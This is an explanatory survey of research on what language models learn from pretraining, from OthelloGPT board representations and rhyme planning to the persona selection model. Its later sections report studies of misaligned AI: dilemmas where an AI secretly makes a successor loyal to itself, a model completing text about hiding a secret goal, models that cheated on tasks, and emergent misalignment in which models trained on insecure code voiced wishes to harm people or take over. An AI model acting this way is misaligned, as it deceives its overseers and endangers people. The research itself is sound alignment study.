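The contestant should therefore keep the original door, but several models answered that the contestant should switch. Their training text probably contained many copies of the classic puzzle and its answer, so the words "three doors" and "host" were good cues for "switch". This fits the strict meaning of a shortcut better than the cipher results do, because the familiar wording led to the classic answer even though the problem had changed. Next-token training rewards using such a cue as long as the classic version is much more common than altered ones.

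Chain-of-thought reasoning helped more on the counterintuitive problems than on the standard ones, though Mistral Large 3 was the main exception to this benefit. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 0.84, so reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. With only 20 problems, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

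## Why do language models learn features the next token does not need?

At every position in a text, a language model computes a vector and uses it to predict the next token. For this prediction, the vector only needs to contain information about that token, but researchers have also found features in it that make no difference to the next token.

The best-known example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, and was never given the board or the rules. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, probes could recover the whole board from the model's vectors. When researchers changed those vectors to represent a different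 board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

The first successful probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Linear probes later performed equally well, once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such a linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The probe was right about 99% of squares and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so the model tracks the flips.

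Other models also learn more than they need to predict the next token. In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at random and affects each visible symbol. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) note in *From States to Dynamics* that transformers trained on the symbols learn the probability of each unseen state. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) review studies in which linear probes predicted tokens beyond the next one.

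In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn call a feature useless for the next token if a perfect predictor of that token would not need it. In Othello, a disc's colour is useless in this sense if flipping the disc would leave the legal moves unchanged. They then trace which part of the training signal produces such features.

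### Three routes for the training signal

Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Take the vector at position $i$ in one layer. The loss can affect how the model computes this vector by three routes:

- In direct learning, the model uses the vector to predict the next token, and the error in that prediction changes the weights.
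- In pre-caching, later positions attend to the vector, so errors in their predictions also change how the model computes it.
- In circuit sharing, the signal doesn't pass through the vector at all. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that training improves at position 50 also runs at position 5, whether or not anything there needs it.

Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $\bar{L}_j$ be the same loss with the vector at position $i$ held constant, so that no gradient passes through it. The total gradient is then

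$$\nabla L = (\nabla L_i - \nabla \bar{L}_i) + \sum_{j>i} (\nabla L_j - \nabla \bar{L}_j) + \sum_j \nabla \bar{L}_j$$

The three terms are, in order, the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. The barred terms cancel when we add the parts, so there is no other route.

Researchers can also block a route and observe what the model fails to learn. Wu and colleagues introduced myopic training, which stops the loss at one position from changing what the model computes at earlier ones. Rofin and colleagues blocked circuit sharing by giving a model one set of weights for early positions and another for late ones.

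### Counting letters

They first tried this on a task called majority. The model receives ten random letters from an alphabet of three, followed by ten copies of whichever letter was most frequent. If letters tie, the copies are a random mix of them. Suppose the sequence begins A, B, A. The most frequent letter so far is A, but the fourth letter is random, so knowing this doesn't help to predict it. The most frequent letter becomes useful only at the tenth letter, where the model has to predict the first copy.

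At that point, an attention head that weighs all the earlier letters equally can find the leader. The same head, with the same weights, also runs at the third letter and finds the leader of the first three. This fits the measurements, in which the feature came mostly from circuit sharing over the random letters, and the pattern reversed at the tenth letter, where the model first needs the leader.

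A second task requires two steps. After the random letters, the model has to produce the letter that most often came right after an A. One layer can mark each position that follows an A, and the next layer can count the letters at the marked positions. A mark never helps to predict the letter after it, so only later positions can reward the model for making it. The table gives accuracy on the first letter that the model can predict:

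| Training | Most frequent letter | Most frequent letter after A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Separate weights for the two halves | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic with separate weights | 96% | 76% |

Without pre-caching, the models could not learn the two-step task. They could solve both tasks without circuit sharing, but it helped spread the features to positions where they were not needed.

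### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

To trace a feature's origin, Rofin and colleagues trained a model, fitted probes to it, and then repeated the whole training run with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form. For a six-layer Othello model, the 95% confidence intervals for the totals were as follows, where a positive number means that the route helped to build the feature:

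| Route | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Squares that don't affect the next move got no clear direct training signal. The model learned them anyway, mostly through circuit sharing and to a lesser extent through pre-caching. This makes sense for Othello, because a disc that is irrelevant on one turn often matters on another. But the model represented these squares less accurately because they got less signal. The accuracy gap was wider in deeper layers, much as the last layers of a rotation-trained network specialise in predicting the angle.

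These numbers come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, and the split between routes varied a lot during a game. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

### How far the board can be trusted

If a model represents some squares less well, its representation of the board may fail in situations where those squares matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why ordinary tests can miss this. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, play could continue until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, even though it has no representation of the board.

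They therefore test longer continuations. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different states should allow different ones. They applied both tests to OthelloGPT, to a version trained on championship games, and to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A perfect model would score 1 on each test:

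| Training data | Treats the same state alike | Finds what distinguishes different states |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi rides, shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi rides, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and linear probes could read the current intersection from their vectors over 90% of the time. But their maps were fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The Othello model trained on championship games fell from 100% valid games to 5% when they replaced 10% of its moves. The one trained on random games stayed at 96% or above however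 many moves they replaced.

Both Othello models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. Random play reaches unusual positions through many different sequences, so tracking the board helps a model predict the next move. A model trained on championship games can probably predict more moves by remembering common sequences. The taxi results are consistent with this explanation, though the random-route data was also the largest set, with 91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million for the shortest routes.

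Some of the fragility may also come from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeats the random-route experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. The next-token model scored 0.65 for treating different routes to the same state alike, and 85% of its routes were valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced, compared with 74% in the original study. Also training the model to predict its own next vector raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

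Even the model trained on random Othello games may not use the board in the way the probes suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few examples, and checked how they labelled other games. A model that generalises from the board should give two games the same label if they reach the same board, and often different labels if they don't. A pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for consistency on matching boards and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining had not helped. The pretrained models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves.

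The direct route would produce this tendency, since it rewards the model only for representing squares that affect the next move. The tendency is also consistent with the probes that read 99% of squares correctly, because a probe is trained to find whatever direction holds the answer, while fine-tuning on a few examples probably relies on the features that are already most prominent.

OthelloGPT's moves are not perfect either. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58, though its first choice is still almost always legal.

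### What later positions contribute to language

To test whether pre-caching matters for language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token extracts from simple children's stories. Ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 nats and myopic ones 3.29, so myopic models gave the true next token less than half the probability that ordinary models did, on a geometric average. Yet probes identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that records how far through the story an extract comes, which depends on the plot as well as nearby words.

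Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller effect. When they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on web text, the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still learned a great deal from context.

The two studies block different gradients. To read an earlier position, a model multiplies that position's vector by two sets of weights, which produce the keys and values used in attention. Wu and colleagues let the current prediction train these weights. Rofin and colleagues stopped the gradient after the keys and values, so their myopic models could not use prediction errors to learn how to read earlier positions. The gap of 0.76 they found therefore probably overstates the value of preparing for later tokens. The two studies' models also differed in size, data and length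 of training.

Wu and colleagues propose another explanation for features that help with later tokens, which they call breadcrumbs. The features most useful now may also be useful later, so the model computes them even without any training signal from later positions. The small gap they measured suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of these features in GPT-2. When they let a model use another network's vectors for the earlier positions, so that it didn't need to prepare for later tokens, its loss improved only from 3.28 to 3.26. Ordinary training therefore gave up very little accuracy on the next token. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the effect of myopic training grew with size.

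They also built a task in which breadcrumbs could not help. At each position the model receives a random number and usually has to repeat it. Occasionally it must instead add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, ordinary models computed the sines in advance and had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models. About 90% of the sines were never used, since the chance that none of the next ten positions requires the sum is 0.99 to the tenth power. A small chance of being useful later is enough for a model to learn a feature, at least in a network with little else to learn.

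#### Looking ahead in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion weights. Retraining it would have been too expensive, so they removed one feature at a time from the trained model. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's vector into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature $w$ they calculated

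$$Q(w) = \frac{\text{change in the predictions of later tokens}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}$$

measuring each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A high value suggests that pre-caching maintains the feature. Features related to code and the structure of text were common at both extremes. One for class and method definitions scored over 13,000, while one for references to scripts and stylesheets scored 0.002.

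They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If models prepared for those tokens through pre-caching, the maps should have relied on features with high $Q$. Instead, the maps relied more on features with low $Q$, which supports the breadcrumbs account for ordinary text. However, $Q$ describes only the finished model, and features may have played a different role earlier in training. A linear map that has to work on all text could also miss a plan that a model makes only at certain points.

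### Plans for a rhyme

The best evidence of such plans comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time, to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, seven words earlier. The researchers could change the likely last word by suppressing these features and adding one for "green", but only at the line break.

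Lindsey and colleagues also report that the planned word affected how the model wrote the rest of the line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their method missed some plans. They say they chose their cases from the successes among a larger number of attempts, so the study shows that planning happens but not how common it is.

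*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found weaker and less consistent planning in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing those vectors changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models used the rhyming word in the first line when they generated the rhyme, so they made almost no use of the information at the line break.

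Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a somewhat different result for Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they strengthened features for a new rhyme. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights often switched to that rhyme, but the words in between did not lead up to it any better. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features' usual strength by seven, which may explain why they found an effect where Ma and Rui found almost none.

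*What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models it covers, and more in larger models and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also post-trained, so its planning does not show what next-token prediction produces on its own.

A model can also learn to plan without pre-caching, because planning can help it predict the next token. One of the researchers behind the Claude study gives an example in an online discussion, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, the model answers "An astronomer". "An" is correct only if the next word starts with a vowel, so looking one word ahead lowers the loss on "An". Similarly, a person who wrote a couplet with "rabbit" in mind probably chose the earlier words to suit it, and guessing the ending helps a model predict those words.

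A "rabbit" feature at the line break is harder to explain this way, because "rabbit" has little bearing on whether the next line starts with "His". The feature seems more likely to come from pre-caching or circuit sharing, but none of these studies traced how it formed during training. The Gemma 2 experiment doesn't settle this either, because its linear maps did not reach seven words ahead.

### What counts as beyond the objective

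Training minimises a language model's loss over the whole sequence, so a feature that improves any later prediction lowers that loss, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. When a story puts Maria's ring in a drawer, the ring's location may not affect the next word, but it affects a word a page later. Similarly, a character's temper may show only in a later conversation. Researchers sometimes describe the state of a game board or a planned rhyme as something a model learned beyond its objective, but that is true only if the objective is the loss on one token.

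Pre-caching therefore lets next-token prediction reward some of the features that speech researchers obtained by making networks predict 12 steps ahead. The reward is less reliable, because a later position must attend to the feature and still have loss that the feature can reduce. In the star graph, following the arrows had already removed that loss. A transformer can also look back at the word "drawer" when needed, so preparing in advance helps mainly when the later position has too few layers left to do the computation itself.

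Features that come only from circuit sharing are better candidates for going beyond the training objective. For example, computing the leader after three letters may not improve any prediction. The model still computes it because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and other positions need the same computation.

Training may never make a feature easy to use if no prediction needs it, however accurate the model becomes. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law.

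## Which behavioural tendencies come from pretraining?

Whether a model agrees with someone who believes in homeopathy depends on whose reply it is predicting, and post-training makes a helpful assistant the default speaker. To find out how much of that assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining, researchers have changed the pretraining text while keeping the later training the same. They have also fine-tuned finished models on one narrow habit and checked what else changed.

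### Why predicting text rewards modelling its writers

Suppose half the members of a forum are enthusiasts for homeopathy and half are sceptics. When asked whether it works, enthusiasts start their replies with "Yes" 90% of the time and sceptics 5% of the time. The rest of the replies start with "No". As with the articles about sport and cooking, the best prediction is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the prefix makes each one. If the prefix doesn't indicate which group the writer belongs to, this average gives "Yes" a probability of 0.475, and the average loss on that word is 0.692 nats. If earlier posts reveal the writer's group and the model uses them, the loss falls to 0.262 nats. This information also helps predict later words, because the writer stays the same throughout the reply, like the voice in a speech recording.

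*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. Predicting text therefore rewards a model for representing a writer's values as well as the style that a prefix shares with its continuation.

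Fictional characters matter for the same reason. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story, completed by a base model, in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants it too and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Representing David's ambitions doesn't give the model those ambitions, and it could also continue a story about a more generous David.

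### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe a theory that they credit to earlier writers. In this theory, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and its traits explain much of the behaviour users see.

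On this theory, each post-training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, and training shifts weight toward characters who would have given the rewarded response. Post-training can still teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool. The character can also vary with the conversation.

Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody seems to have trained for. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". AIs in takeover stories often have this goal, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. But because the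 researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, the completion shows only which goal the model predicts for such an AI. It doesn't show that the model tends to have a secret goal.

Other evidence comes from the models' internal vectors. Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues review, found a direction in these vectors that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding a direction from an early version of the model to the finished assistant's vectors still strengthens the trait. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion equally well in base models and in their post-trained versions.

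These results show that pretraining supplies features for traits and that a post-trained model can still use them, but not how strongly the assistant expresses a trait by default. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, post-training mostly changed the strength of the traits, and suppressed them mainly during training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned in post-training, which would bias the evidence towards their theory. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. In the studies they review, such features often concerned refusals or questions about the model's own emotions.

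Some model behaviour doesn't resemble any character's. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model simulating the Assistant badly, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will get it wrong when writing a character who should know it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any strange behaviour could be a failed simulation. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws a more testable prediction from the theory, that examining a base model should reveal a lot about how its post-trained version behaves.

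### Does anything besides the character have aims?

If the Assistant explains everything an AI system does, making the system safe means giving this character good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it does, and describe a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the model only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it.
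- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters, and those choices can serve a goal that no character has.

A hypothetical model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics illustrates the router view. It could simulate a character who knows the results and lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. Either way, the user gets a false impression, but a search for signs of lying might miss the second case.

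One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that isn't the Assistant's. A user's message offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it strongly prefers not to do, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it. In one version, heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, while the base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

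Post-training created a tendency that the base model lacked, and it appeared even in the user's half of the conversation. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that the Assistant steers the simulation that produces it. But the experiment doesn't decide between the views, because a shoggoth with the same preferences would give the same result, as would an operating system in which the Assistant's traits leak into other characters.

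Some of Claude's behaviour outside conversations is evidence against a strong shoggoth view, which holds that the model has its own goals behind the assistant character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. They saw no sign that it was pursuing goals when it did this.

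Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse characters learned in pretraining because that is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character. Their theory could therefore become less accurate if post-training gets much longer, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

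### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

If an assistant draws on characters from its pretraining text, changing how AI systems behave in that text should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained on the same collection without most of the documents about AI. A list of keywords flagged 9.3% of the main training data for removal.
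- One model trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- Another trained on the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

To measure tendencies, the researchers described a situation to the model and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The base models received a prompt saying that they were an AI.

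Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Tice and colleagues held out 1,503 questions based on textbooks and generated no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, all four models had been through the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

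| Pretraining text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The effect persisted through post-training on more than two million conversations and after Tice and colleagues trained the finished models further on programming and multiple-choice questions. Filtering helped less, perhaps because a model that has never read about an AI in such a situation has no example of a good choice.

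The misaligned examples are harder to interpret. They raised the score on the article questions by six points but didn't change it on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour if it represents that behaviour clearly. But the model's misalignment score had already dropped early in the last stage of pretraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and they have no explanation for the drop.

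Misaligned documents had a much larger effect when Tice and colleagues added them only in a final stage of one billion tokens. The base model then made misaligned choices on 74% of article questions and 68% of held-out ones. After post-training, it still made them on 43% of article questions, more than the unfiltered model. Misaligned text can therefore raise the held-out score and have a lasting effect, but it didn't when it was spread throughout training.

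Each question appears with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position. Its score of 45%, and the 51% of the model with misaligned examples, may partly reflect confusion. Scores of 9% and 74% are too far from 50% for confusion to explain them. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than recognising a temptation in the middle of a long task, and the models were too weak to be tested on that.

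The effect also seems fairly narrow. Stories about kind and reliable AI characters were much less effective than documents about the risky situations in the test. Scores on standard personality questionnaires hardly changed, apart from some negative traits, and post-training removed most of those differences. The models may have learned something closer to how an AI acts in certain dilemmas than to a general good character.

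Aligned pretraining isn't the only way to get a low score. OLMo-2 7B, a public model with its own post-training, made misaligned choices on 8% of the article questions when given the same helpful prompt. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training data targeted misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in their test. Tendencies from pretraining may persist more easily when post-training doesn't target them. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

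### Early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests the effect of timing with more closely matched data. Minder and colleagues wrote a list of values and had a language model add short first-person comments based on the list to about 10% of pretraining documents. A marker before each comment identified the assistant as the speaker. One model with 3 billion weights received the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, and another received them only near the end. Both learned to predict the same tokens overall and had the same post-training.

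In AI dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. Late comments barely changed how the model ranked values such as truthfulness and creativity. But they worked as well as early comments, or better, at helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found late training efficient. Adding aligned documents only in the last billion tokens cut misaligned choices to 1% before post-training, versus 9% when the documents appeared throughout. After post-training, the rate was 9% for both. The late documents described situations close to those in the test, while Minder and colleagues tested values in situations unlike those in their comments. Late training may be enough to teach expected behaviour in familiar situations,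 while earlier training may matter more for applying a value to new ones. A comparison of early and late training that used the same documents and tests would be more convincing.

In the dilemmas, early comments helped only when the post-training conversations expressed the same persona as the comments. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed all mention of one of the written values from post-training. The model with early comments still cited the missing value, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without comments never did. Some content therefore passed from pretraining into the assistant without later examples of it.

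Minder and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. They post-trained on 300,000 single-turn conversations with no reinforcement learning, which is much less post-training than commercial models receive. The advantage in the dilemmas was also only 4 points for a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, so it's hard to predict how large the advantage would be at the scale of leading models.

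### Values that reward models inherit

Post-training can also carry values over from pretraining through the reward model, which scores possible answers. Developers use these scores to train an assistant. They usually make the reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. They then compared the scores for words on two lists compiled by psychologists, one for agency, or individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and one for communion, or relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

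Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

The reward models had started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so the difference could have come from post-training. Christian and colleagues therefore checked next-token probabilities in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found the same pattern.

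They also searched for the words on which post-trained versions of the models differ most. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the word's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

The logarithms measure how much more likely the word is in Llama than in Gemma, and the first factor lowers the score of words that are unlikely in both. With invented numbers, a word with probability 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama scores 0.347. A word with probability one billionth in Gemma and one millionth in Llama scores only 0.0000035, although it is a thousand times more likely in Llama. When the models were asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights.

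Christian and colleagues tested whether further training removes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same ranked answers with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On another dataset, the gap shrank as they used more pairs, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

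Two reward models from other researchers showed a large gap even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved that model's biases. Further training can reduce an inherited preference, but the amount needed depends on the starting model and probably on the training method.

One-word answers are a narrow measure of values, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance because it is consistent across prompts and model sizes. The results don't show what in pretraining caused it, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as in their training text.

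### Emergent misalignment as a test of selection

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from one narrow habit to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". They can use it to test whether fine-tuning creates tendencies or selects existing ones, because the training examples contained only code.

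Marks and colleagues explain it as an inference about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model divides possible assistants into three kinds. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule changes their shares after one example in which the assistant adds a security flaw that nobody asked for:

| Kind of assistant | Share before | Chance of adding the flaw | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and well-meaning | 98% | 0.1% | 20% |
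| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three kinds would probably write it, so the example provides almost no evidence and the shares barely change. Researchers tested this by adding such requests to the training prompts without changing the code in the answers, a method they call inoculation prompting. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't be the cause, and what the answer implies in its context must matter.

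But the calculation predicts the direction of the change better than its size. If careless assistants initially made up 20% of the total, one example would raise the malicious share only to 11%. Nobody knows the true shares, so the theory fits either a large effect or a small one. The calculation also implies that repeated examples would soon make the malicious kind almost certain, while *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 35% after fine-tuning. A malicious character needn't give misaligned answers every time, but Marks and colleagues agree that treating fine-tuning purely as an update on evidence is too strong.

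Experiments on internal features give more direct support. In four open models, misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and for being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models lowered their rate to about 1%. Marks and colleagues recount that the feature in GPT-4o that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

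#### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to learn than a bad habit confined to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes this view to Soligo and colleagues and suggests why it might be true. If the base model already has a set of directions for bad characters, training can lower the loss by moving along them, which takes less change than learning a rule about code. The two explanations would then be compatible.

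*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead examines whether bad behaviour spreads to prompts that the base model represents similarly to the fine-tuning examples. This account also traces the spread to pretraining, but without invoking a character. It could explain inoculation prompting too, since changing a prompt changes how the model represents it. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need prompts that the model represents similarly but that imply different characters.

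If fine-tuning selects from what pretraining taught, the amount of misaligned material in pretraining should affect how far misalignment spreads beyond the trained task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) tested this with small models and artificial tasks, varying the share of a misaligned variant in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. The share had little effect on the spread for an easy task. For a hard task, the spread, measured relative to the change in the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The hard-task result better fits the idea that fine-tuning selects from what pretraining taught. But even the lowest share was large, so the models may already have learned all they needed about the easy variant.

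*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to get high scores by cheating on tasks, which then led to other bad behaviour. Training on documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misalignment. This suggests that the spread depended at least partly on what the cheating implied about character.

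Tice and colleagues found that models pretrained on aligned examples still became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Making good AI characters more common in pretraining data may not help if the fine-tuning examples are strong evidence of a bad character. By contrast, the documents that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues changed what kind of character the cheating was evidence of.

### Separating the text from the objective

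Tice and colleagues kept the next-token loss the same and changed the training text. The resulting models made misaligned choices 1% and 74% of the time, depending on what the final documents described. The experiments show that text can change a tendency, but not that next-token prediction favours either good or bad behaviour. The objective rewards a model for representing how writers and characters behave, and the text determines which behaviour that is.

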